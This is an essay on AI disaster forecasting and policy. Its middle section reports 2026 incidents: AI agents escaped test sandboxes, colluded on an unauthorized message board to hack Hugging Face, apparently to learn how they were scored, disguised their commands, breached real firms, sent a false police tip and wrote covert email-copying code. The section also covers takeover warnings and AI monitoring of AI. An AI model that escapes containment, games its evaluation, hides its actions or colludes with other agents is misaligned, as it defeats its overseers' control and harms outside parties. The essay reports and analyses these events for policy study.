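There may be no warning shot in any case. The Metaculus forecasts of October 2025, which gave the smaller disaster an 80 per cent chance before 2032 and the larger one 40 per cent, provide a rough idea of the odds. If disasters of each size arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance that the first one to reach the smaller threshold also reaches the larger one is

ln(1 − 0.40) ÷ ln(1 − 0.80) = 0.32

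or about one in three. (The corresponding figure calculated earlier was one half, but that allowed for several disasters before 2032, and this covers only the first.)

Lawmakers also need time to respond. Congress took 790 days to pass a law after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. At the rate these forecasts imply, there is a 16 per cent chance of a larger disaster within 790 days of a smaller one. The chance that the smaller disaster comes first and Congress then has 790 days to react is therefore about 0.68 × 0.84, or 57 per cent. Very few people had forecast the larger disaster, so the precise number means little. But anyone who accepts forecasts of roughly this size should not count on a smaller disaster coming early enough for Congress to act before a larger one.

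People who think a catastrophe could come suddenly usually conclude that governments must act on forecasts. But the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction on almost any new technology, since someone can always imagine a disaster that comes without warning. Bommasani and colleagues partly answer this by asking how much risk an AI model adds to what people already face from older tools such as search engines. This test rules out some bad arguments for regulation, but it doesn't help much with a danger that older tools never posed, such as a model evading its developer's control.

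### Who gains from predicting disaster

Sceptics can also discount these forecasts because many of the people making them stand to benefit. Researchers who predict a disaster can ask for money to prevent it, as Wallach and Allen could in 2008. When the head of an AI company warns that its products might be catastrophically powerful, investors may take the warning mainly as a sign that the products work well. A large company might also welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

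The last suspicion fits SB 53 poorly, because the bill's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They fall on Anthropic, which supported the bill, and spare small companies. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two trade associations that opposed it, had as much reason to play down the danger as safety researchers have to exaggerate it.

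History suggests that companies hide risks at least as readily as they exaggerate them. Bommasani and colleagues discuss tobacco firms that suppressed research on their products' harms, and oil companies whose own documents described the risks of climate change. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives. Still, these cases are a reason not to dismiss a company's warning about its own product merely because it might help the share price.

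A forecaster's motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they cannot show whether the forecast is right. Results from an outside laboratory would be better evidence than a chief executive's warning or a lobbyist's reassurance, so it is unfortunate that California and New York both removed independent audits from their bills.

### Drafting the emergency rules now

If governments are likely to act in a hurry after a disaster, they could write the rules beforehand and keep them ready. For AI, this would mean deciding who may order a company to suspend a model, what evidence the order requires, how long it lasts and who can overturn it.

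In the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain saved time by having a law drafted in advance, but the law did not fit the emergency especially well. Officials had drafted an emergency bill after a 2016 exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic. They adapted it in 2020, and the Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it. Most of its provisions were due to expire after two years. But the officials had planned for influenza, and the government imposed its lockdowns mainly under a public health law from 1984. Police had not practised using the new act's powers over potentially infectious people, and when prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under those powers, they found that all of them were mistaken.

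SB 1047 contained a modest version of this idea. It would have required each developer to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure. The second requirement matters more as businesses come to depend on AI. If hospitals and power companies run on a model, suspending it could itself cause a disaster, so it is better to assess that risk before ordering a shutdown. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement. The Office of Emergency Services will receive incident reports, but the act gives it no power to stop a model.

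A government could abuse such powers, for example by declaring an emergency to punish a company it dislikes. Short time limits and quick court review would reduce that risk. The risk remains even if the powers aren't written in advance, because a legislature can create them within days of an accident, probably with fewer limits.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast that persuades people to take precautions can make itself false. Suppose an AI disaster has a 40 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years if nobody does anything new. Suppose also that governments respond in proportion to the published forecast, so that a forecast of 10 per cent reduces the danger by a tenth and a forecast of 50 per cent halves it. If *f* is the published forecast, the actual chance is

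0.4 × (1 − *f*)

A published forecast of 40 per cent will be wrong, because precautions will reduce the chance of an accident to 24 per cent. A published forecast of 24 per cent will also be wrong, because governments will take fewer precautions and the chance will be about 30 per cent. Only a forecast of 29 per cent, the solution to *f* = 0.4 × (1 − *f*), stays accurate after publication.

Real governments don't respond so neatly, but the example shows why a forecaster might exaggerate. Someone who wants a good score should publish 29 per cent, while someone who wants to prevent the disaster should publish a much higher figure. In this example, a forecast of 100 per cent would remove the danger entirely. The exaggeration might save lives the first time, but after several such forecasts had failed, governments would probably stop responding, and an honest warning would then achieve less.

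Self-defeating forecasts are also hard to judge afterwards, because if the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always claim to have prevented it. One remedy is to publish two forecasts, one with extra precautions and one without them. Saeri and colleagues did this in their Delphi study, which asked experts about the next five years under both conditions. If governments then take those precautions, only the forecast that assumed them can be tested directly.

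Another remedy is to compare places that acted with places that did not. Defenders of the expensive Y2K repairs said the spending had prevented chaos in January 2000, but countries such as Italy, which had spent far less, also had few problems. This suggests the danger was smaller than many people had feared. The repairs were not necessarily wasted, though, because Italy relied less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed. The state AI laws may one day allow a similar comparison, but it would be a weak one. The same few companies sell the same models everywhere, so a precaution that California requires will usually protect people in Texas as well.

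## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. News of similar break-ins by other companies' agents followed, and American officials spent the rest of the year deciding what to do about them. Their response is the closest test so far of the political half of the CNET prediction. Nobody died, and the damage seems to have been far below the billion-dollar thresholds that forecasters use, so the episode can show how governments respond to a warning shot but not to a catastrophe.

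### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep software under test away from other computers. Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. A company might do this to find out the most a model can do, but it makes the sandbox more important, and in this case the sandbox failed.

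Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face over the internet. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that they also got into accounts on four other services. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and admitted on 21 July that its own models were responsible. If that account is complete, for eight days OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know it needed to, which is an example of Norbert Wiener's point about off switches.

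The agents exposed a limited amount of private data and some passwords for Hugging Face's internal messaging, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said customers' data and Hugging Face's services were unaffected.

The best evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how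 OpenAI's system scored the agents' performance. In about 7 per cent of the records that the researchers examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they had run.

Paul Scharre warned about the flaws that identical machines share. These agents also shared their discoveries, so when one agent found a weakness, the others could use it too.

The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and it did not establish when OpenAI first knew. The researchers could not question the unreleased model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had removed "many important details" about this model from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Both statements could be true,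 because the researchers' conclusions were about what the agents did, while Hawley wanted to know whether the company had been reckless.

The attack was an accident by the definitions used so far, because neither OpenAI nor anyone else intended the harm. It would still count as an accident if someone had been reckless, though recklessness would matter a great deal in court.

### Other incidents in 2026

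On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. In each case somebody had connected the test to the internet by mistake. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that one model was supposed to attack a fictional company but instead reached a real business with a similar name, where it downloaded users' data and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that real computers installed. These cases resemble the accidents Wallach and Allen had in mind, in which a machine does roughly what its designers asked in a situation they did not foresee.

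The table also draws on Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* and on what the companies and American officials disclosed in the autumn.

| When | Developer | What the model did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic | broke into three organizations during tests | copied and deleted data; malicious software on real computers |
| May | Google | broke into three companies during a test | not known |
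| May and August | Anthropic | sent 20 visa applications to the State Department | none, as the department processed none of them |
| June | OpenAI | accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | not known |
| July | OpenAI | attacked Hugging Face | limited private data exposed |
| July | Anthropic | sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | a false lead |
| disclosed in September | OpenAI | used two American agencies' websites in unexpected ways | none, according to OpenAI |
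| disclosed in November | OpenAI | wrote programs to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them | none |

The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted about 340 reported incidents in the 30 days up to 7 August. That is 11.3 a day, slightly above its previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. A few well-documented cases influenced the political reaction more than the total did.

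A false alarm in November shows how hard it can be to assign blame. After failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought AI might be responsible. He also said he was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. The aviation agency's problem turned out to involve the installation of a router, while JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Nobody found evidence that linked the failures to malicious AI. If the failures had killed people, the government might have responded as if AI had caused them.

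### What the companies did first

The companies paused some of their work before any government required it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause further training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate other software.

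OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. This was probably the most costly response anyone made to the risk in 2026. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders can do little to check what it has stopped. Within six weeks of admitting responsibility for the attack, OpenAI had begun to release the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In a letter published on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited reports that this model was harder to audit and more prone to deception (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

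Some company leaders asked for more than pauses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September that the industry should slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Losses that large would meet the damage threshold in the LEAP survey. But he forecast only what agents might be able to do, so he would not be proved wrong if no takeover had happened by September 2027.

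### Letters, subpoenas and a hearing

Congress's response began on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's admission, when House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing. In August, House members wrote to the company through Representative Casar's office. They wanted hearings, a full investigation and federal rules to prevent a similar incident.

Two senators then pressed OpenAI for information, citing the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September, Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked it to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

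The attack was eight weeks old by then, so it alone cannot explain the timing. Hawley said that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted him, and his letter drew on the METR findings of 26 August. Lawmakers also seemed to be reacting to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week over the companies' conduct, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley's letter mentioned both the break-in and researchers' warnings that AI might threaten human existence. He was therefore responding to both an accident and a forecast, and it is hard to say whether either alone would have prompted the inquiry.

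Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. He wanted AI developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers, who have to pay when a faulty product hurts someone. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Painter asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

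State officials went further because they had powers they could use at once. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also describes a letter in which attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, citing the incidents and warnings from people inside the industry. Iowa's attorney general led a group from 15 states, including Texas and Utah, that sought information from OpenAI about the attack, so the concern extended beyond states run by Democrats.

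In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents and signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside checks on AI, which legislators had dropped from SB 53 in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 provided for private organizations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Both bills had been before the legislature since February 2025, more than a year before the attack, so the incidents did not produce the idea, though they may have helped the bills through their final stages.

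The federal investigation with the most legal force also started too early to be purely a reaction to the break-ins. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* called this the first official American enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. But the FTC had taken its early steps before OpenAI admitted responsibility in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The incidents appear to have widened an existing inquiry. In October the FTC subpoenaed documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following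 safety failures*.

The FTC can act without a new AI law because existing law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* explains that a company might have acted unfairly if it failed to contain an agent that could foreseeably do harm, and deceptively if it exaggerated how well its safeguards worked.

Making developers liable for all harm, as Hawley wants, would be more complicated. Courts would have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, what counts as a defect in something designed to act by itself, and whether victims can claim for lost data. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested a simpler view, that AI is a tool and nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. That view works well for misuse but is less helpful for the Hugging Face attack, where nobody told the agents to attack the company. It does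 still keep attention on the people who ran the test.

### A voluntary accord and a demand for reports

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised to set up internal controls and let outside auditors check them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound.

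Trump also signed an executive order that day that mainly directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It puts no obligations on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopts it, existing laws could cover more or fewer systems.

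Blumenthal was right that nobody can enforce the accord itself, but it may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The FTC might also have a deception case against a company that publicly promises an audit and never holds one.

The administration responded more firmly ten days later, after a much less harmful incident. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted the 20 visa applications through a public form. Anthropic had discovered this and other incidents in late September. On 9 October, the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, demanded that all AI companies report incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process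 is not optional," they said in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

This demand is broader than California's SB 53, which requires reports of a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. SB 53 almost certainly would not have covered the visa applications. But violations of SB 53 can be fined, whereas the officials named no penalty and did not say how they would enforce their demand. A company that ignored the demand would risk angering the president, which could harm it, but it is unclear which law the company would have broken.

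The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on the risks and assigned Emil Michael, a defence official, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

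Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set some dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and each will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That wording closely matches the summer's break-ins, so the incidents did affect the accord's content. The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, but they still don't force it to keep them.

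Other governments had less direct control over the companies. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It could reduce the risk that one country mistakes an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not prevent the escape. The leaders of Finland and Norway went much further in a September declaration, calling for compulsory testing before release and a legal ban on models that fail. If a large country adopted this proposal, it would be one of the strictest AI rules anywhere.

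### Which responses the incidents caused

An official step that follows an accident may not be a response to it. India's central bank, for example, published draft guidance on 24 June that would require banks to be able to switch off their AI models. If it had appeared a month later, it would have looked like a response to the Hugging Face attack. The table addresses whether the main American steps were responses to the accidents they followed.

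| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding? | Under way before July? | Did officials cite the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August and September | company pauses; shelved release | no | no | companies' own decisions |
| 9 September | Hawley's inquiry | no, a request for answers | no | yes, along with researchers' warnings |
| September | California's investigation and subpoena | yes, for OpenAI | no | yes |
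| by 1 October | SB 813 and AB 1405 | yes | yes, since February 2025 | unclear |
| 25 September | US–China incident channel | no | unclear | unclear |
| 29 September | White House accord | no | unclear | yes, afterwards |
| 30 September | FTC investigation; subpoenas in October | yes, for companies that receive a subpoena | yes, early steps | yes |
| 9 October | demand for incident reports | officials say so, but no stated penalty | no | yes |
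| 3 December | dates for the accord | no | no | indirectly |

The incidents clearly led to several investigations and the demand for reports. They probably also affected the accord and the scope of the FTC's inquiry. California's two bills, the only new statutes in the table, were already in progress. The latest federal step came 135 days after OpenAI's admission, and none of the federal steps is a new rule with a penalty. After the stock market crash of 2010, which also caused no deaths, the SEC had a binding rule in 35 days. The response to the 11 September attacks was far larger.

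The closest thing to a response of that size was a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September. It would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Sanders justified it by saying that the technology was escaping the companies' control. The incidents put this drastic measure on the agenda but did not make it likely to pass.

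### Why there was no stronger response

One explanation is that the break-ins did too little visible harm. The families of people killed in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes campaigned for a new law, but the Hugging Face attack killed no one and produced no pictures for television. The main victim was a company, which agreed in September to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. Nvidia signed the accord and sells chips to AI developers, so it has little reason to campaign against them.

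The visa applications did no known damage, yet within a day the White House responded with a firmer statement than it had made in more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. This may be because the government itself was the target this time, and because Trump had just created a body whose job was to respond. That would fit the earlier accidents, where the speed of the response depended more on whether an official already had the job and the authority to respond than on the number of deaths.

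John Kingdon's theory suggests a different obstacle, the lack of a finished proposal with enough support. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little in response, and a bill to protect children online has stalled repeatedly. California, by contrast, had two bills waiting and passed both. In September 2026, Hawley wanted liability, Sanders wanted a pause, and OpenAI wanted national testing standards with independent assessments and compulsory incident reports. Congress had not agreed on any of these proposals, and an accident does not make members agree on one.

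Industry influence is harder to judge. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance said at the accord's launch that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and the companies got a pledge with no penalties. Yet OpenAI was publicly asking for compulsory rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. OpenAI may have risked little by asking while the president opposed new rules, and a national law might replace stricter state ones, but neither point shows that the companies blocked anything. At most, the evidence suggests that officials chose the option the whole industry would accept.

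Competition with China is the explanation with the most direct support, because officials gave it themselves. The administration has long said that the United States must win a race to dominate AI, and in 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. In late September 2026, after two months of disclosures, he wrote that he would "only encourage AI". He added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". In its statement on the visa applications, the Force promised that America would lead the world in super intelligence.

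The president gave competition with China as the reason for opposing regulation, but might have opposed it anyway. The agreement on an incident channel also shows that some cooperation was possible despite the rivalry. The government was sometimes willing to use its powers over AI companies. In June, a month before the attack, it had ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That order limited what foreigners could use, but a safety rule would also limit what American companies could build, and a government worried about China would probably avoid that.

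These explanations are largely compatible. Trump opposed new rules, mainly citing the race with China, and Congress had no agreed bill to send him. Because the incidents did so little harm, neither faced much political backlash for the lack of new rules. The break-ins cannot show whether the same opposition would survive an accident that killed several hundred people. If it did, lack of harm would no longer be a credible explanation for the weak response. If Congress instead passed a strict law within months of such an accident, 2026 would look more like the years before the 737 MAX crashes, when policy was moving towards lighter regulation until the deaths reversed it.

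## Accident records and how the forecasts have fared

Checking forecasts of an AI disaster against events requires a list of accidents, preferably compiled by people with no forecast to defend. The closest available sources are incident databases, public collections of reported harms or near harms involving AI systems. Two of the best known hold thousands of cases, but nobody can use them to calculate how often autonomous systems cause accidents, and most of the incidents are far too small to show whether a forecast of catastrophe was right.

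### How the databases collect cases

Sean McGregor started what became the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that he wanted AI companies to learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. American law requires the aviation industry to report incidents (AI Incident Database, *Initial Collection Methodology*). AI companies had no such duty, so the database relies on news stories found by volunteers and its own editors.

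The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Examples on its site include a driverless car that kills a pedestrian, a trading program that crashes a market and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. The database also covers deliberate harm, so it lists accidents and misuse together.

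By 13 October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 news reports (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). By mid-May 2026 it held 6,173 reports (McGregor, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (August 2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July, the last numbered 1618.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes roughly these steps:

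1. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the events that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.
3. The models sort the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes whichever label is most common among them.
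4. Another model writes a title and summary, and merges the event with any existing entry that seems to describe the same thing.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on news stories, which the OECD does not check for accuracy. In September 2026 the monitor showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 14 September, and about 17,048 when its newest entry was dated 16 September. The number of past accidents cannot fall, so the drop of nearly 600 must come from how the monitor sorts, merges or displays its entries. It may have happened because the OECD has been relabelling entries from before November 2024 with its current method.

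### Warnings in the accident record

In February 2026 Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, warned investors that AI could bankrupt software companies and that the stock market might fall sharply. The OECD's monitor logged his warning as an AI hazard. The accompanying explanation, *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies*, says no harm had occurred but calls the risk credible.

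Of the 17 newest entries in the mid-September copy of the monitor with the higher total, eight were hazards, and most of those were reports of warnings about AI. One covered Dario Amodei's warning that agents might be able to take over the internet. Two more, both dated 12 September, covered the same call by company leaders to slow AI development. Anyone who cites the monitor's total as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous is therefore partly citing other people's warnings about AI.

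Removing these entries greatly reduces the total. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and used language models to discard hazards and merge duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor, about a third of the number that monitor displayed. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers told the models to keep records separate when unsure, to avoid erasing incidents through wrong merges.

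### Why a count is not an accident rate

Even a list with no duplicates would not give an accident rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count mixes three things, which amounts to

recorded harms = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. AI use also grew quickly in those years, so the rise could have happened whether each use became more or less dangerous. For example, if people used AI agents three times as much as the year before, each use was half as likely to do harm, and journalists reported twice as large a share of the harm, the number of reports would triple (3 × 0.5 × 2) even though the agents had become safer.

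Airline regulators can calculate crashes per flight, but outsiders can't calculate a similar rate for AI agents because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many tasks agents carry out. A task is also a less natural unit than a flight, since one might take a minute and another a week.

Like the use of AI, the reporting of incidents changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures that they would once have covered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the media favour surprising or controversial events, and that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on reports in English. Slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report, according to *Safe by Benchmark,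 Unsafe in Practice* (2026).

The companies could fill many of these gaps, but McGregor thinks fear of lawsuits stops them, because a victim's lawyer could use a frank internal record of what went wrong. Companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' main sample.

The editors' interests also affect the count. The 148 new entries include a large group from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed faked videos around its election and went looking for earlier cases. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often incidents occur.

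Each entry also counts as one incident, whatever its size. The attack on Hugging Face is Incident 1604, and a scam that used an AI-made picture of a missing puppy to get money from a Florida couple is Incident 1477. Mengesha and colleagues looked for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries described whole groups of users.

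Another new entry concerns the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria, which killed more than 50,000 people. Google's phone alert system reportedly underestimated the earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Nobody knows how many lives a warning would have saved, so the deaths attributable to the failure could outnumber those in the rest of the database or add little to the total.

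Few of the new entries resemble the accident that Wallach and Allen expected. By Atherton's grouping, 52 of the 148 are scams or political influence campaigns, which are misuse. Another 18 concern robots, driverless vehicles and other systems acting in the physical world, and 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity, some of which are also misuse. An older case fits better, because nobody intended it and a designer probably would not have foreseen it. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition.

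The databases are more useful for large events than for small ones. A scam can easily go unreported, but if a machine killed several hundred people, journalists would almost certainly cover the deaths, though they might not learn that a machine was responsible. The lack of such an entry is therefore better evidence than the total number of entries, and researchers can examine the few serious candidates one at a time.

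### The South African gun

The South African cannon that Wallach and Allen cited was an anti-aircraft gun. It fired out of control during an army exercise at Lohatlha in October 2007, about a month after the CNET article, and killed nine soldiers. A computer could help aim the gun, and the Moral Machines post called it a "semiautonomous robotic cannon". If its software had initiated the firing, the accident would have fulfilled the CNET prediction on a small scale.

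A computer fault probably did not cause the South African gun accident, though early press reports raised the possibility. When the country's defence minister presented the findings of an official inquiry in early 2008, he reportedly blamed a small pin that had sheared in the mechanism that turned the gun. An army's inquiry into its own accident is not conclusive, but it is better evidence than speculation from the first few days. If the inquiry was right, the failure was mechanical and could have happened in a much older weapon.

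### The drones in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. A panel of experts reporting to the United Nations Security Council in March 2021 described its use against retreating fighters in Libya the previous year. Some newspapers took this to be the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people down. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo writes only that the drone "may have been used".

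According to the panel, the weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator. That does not establish that they attacked this way in Libya, where an operator might have guided each one by hand. The lack of a connection is also a weak test of autonomy, because many older homing missiles need no contact with anyone after launch.

The doubt about whether the drones acted autonomously hardly matters for the forecasts, which concern accidents. If the drones attacked the fighters they had been sent to attack, the harm was intended. The attack would count as an accident only if the drones had selected people whom nobody meant to hit, and the panel did not report that.

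### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart until someone repaired them by hand.

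Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. That is over five times the damage in the smaller Metaculus disaster. The incident is also the clearest example of Scharre's point about identical copies, since millions of machines encountered the same trigger within about an hour. A House subcommittee held a hearing in September, but no new federal law followed.

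Few people call the CrowdStrike outage an AI disaster, because it required no machine judgment. The program followed a bad instruction in the only way it could. But an automatic checking tool had wrongly passed the file containing that instruction, and customers' computers installed it without human approval. CrowdStrike's software was therefore autonomous only in the limited sense that a thermostat is.

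### Three more candidates

Lists of AI disasters usually leave out two accidents from June 2009, perhaps because nobody then called the machines involved AI. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Three weeks later, faulty signalling equipment on the Washington Metro failed to detect a stopped train. The automatic control system kept a second train moving towards it, the driver braked too late, and nine people died. In 2012 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety rules for underground railways for the first time.

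The most serious candidate for an autonomous-system accident in 2026 may be a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February. Atherton lists it as a case in which a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system was "reportedly" implicated. The strike would be a graver accident than any of the break-ins if the system selected the school and nobody reviewed the choice, but the system was not autonomous if it only suggested the target and officers approved it.

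### Scoring the candidates

The table judges each event by what an ordinary CNET reader would probably have expected in 2007, and it gives two verdicts on cause.

The narrow reading requires that the system interpreted its surroundings and chose an action, and that this choice was the main cause of the harm. The broad reading requires only that a machine acted without approval and contributed to the harm. "Partly" in the last column means that the response included new powers or a new institution but was much smaller than the response to 11 September.

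| Event | By 2012? | Hundreds killed? | Cause, narrow reading | Cause, broad reading | Political response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African gun, 2007 | yes | no, 9 | probably not | probably not | no |
| Air France, 2009 | yes | yes, 228 | no | yes | no |
| Washington Metro, 2009 | yes | no, 9 | no | yes | partly |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | yes | no deaths | no | yes | no |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | yes | no deaths | no | yes | no |
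| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | no | no, 1 | arguably | yes | no |
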